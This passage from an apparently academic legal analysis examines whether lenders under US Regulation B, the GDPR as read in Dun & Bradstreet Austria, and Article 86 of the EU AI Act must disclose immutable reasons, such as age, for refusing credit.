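A US lender could not lawfully withhold the reasons in this way. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B require creditors to give specific reasons, in practice no more than four, when they refuse credit. Barocas and colleagues report that a creditor must disclose the "actual reasons for denial" and may not leave out any principal reason. The passages they quote make no exception for factors outside the applicant's control. If the rule covered the invented lender and age was a principal reason for refusing B, the lender could not replace it with income just because B can change income.

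The duty still leaves lenders some freedom in choosing a principal reason, because neither the Act nor the regulation clearly defines the term. Under the official interpretation, they also need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, a lender can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". By the same logic, the lender could write "age" in B's letter without stating that B was too young, or by how much.

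This fits the law's mixed purposes. The Senate committee behind the 1976 requirement expected that lenders would discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions, and that applicants would learn where their credit fell short. To discourage discrimination, an explanation has to give the true reasons, including immutable ones. To help applicants improve their credit, it has to give reasons they can act on, but the regulation does not require lenders to say what change would be enough.

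In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from its Regulation B. Disparate impact occurs when a rule that looks neutral harms a protected group more than others. The National Association of Consumer Advocates objected in its *Comments on Equal Credit Opportunity Act Regulation B Proposed Rule* (2025) that this would overturn five decades of official interpretation. The proposal concerns which reasons are lawful, not which ones a lender must disclose, but disclosure is less useful to applicants if they have fewer grounds to challenge what they learn.

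### What European law requires

Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that the GDPR gives people no binding right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the regulation does give them one, at least for fully automated decisions that significantly affect them.

In that case, a mobile phone company refused a customer in Austria a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit score. The scoring company told the customer only that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and the information it supplied suggested very good credit. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought the scoring company should disclose, among other things, which personal data it had used, such as date of birth, address and sex.

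The Court held that the explanation is mainly meant to let people express their view and contest the decision, so they must be able to understand which of their personal data the company used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. But the Court added that it might be enough to tell a person the extent to which different data would have led to a different result, which is essentially what a counterfactual explanation does.

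The judgment does not discuss immutable features, so its effect on them can only be inferred. Telling B to earn 50 would probably not be enough by itself, because it would not show B that the lender had used age. A list of the data used, together with counterfactuals that vary both age and income, would be much more likely to suffice. A company also cannot refuse simply because the information is a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. This partly answers the worry that a second explanation would reveal too much of the model.

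Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right to an explanation. According to the text in RGPD's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, it applies when a decision based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems significantly affects a person in a way they believe harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. These systems include ones that assess people's creditworthiness. The person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of the "main elements of the decision". Unlike the GDPR right, this one does not require the decision to be fully automated.

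Article 86 does not distinguish between features that people can and cannot change. If age was one of the main elements of B's refusal, the natural reading is that the lender has to say so. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC supports a demanding interpretation, arguing that explanations must let consumers challenge decisions effectively.

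It is less clear when lenders have to comply. The AI Act began to apply generally on 2 August 2026, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the amendments of July 2026 did not change that date. Those amendments, published on EUR-Lex, postponed only the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for systems such as credit scoring. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it appears to apply already. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so a lender could argue that no credit-scoring system legally counts as high-risk until those rules take effect.

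The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems already in use before the postponed date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities and their suppliers must comply by August 2030 even if their systems don't change. Read literally, the exemption could free a private lender from Article 86 for as long as it kept an old scoring system essentially unchanged. Its applicants would still have their rights under the GDPR, but only if the decision was fully automated.
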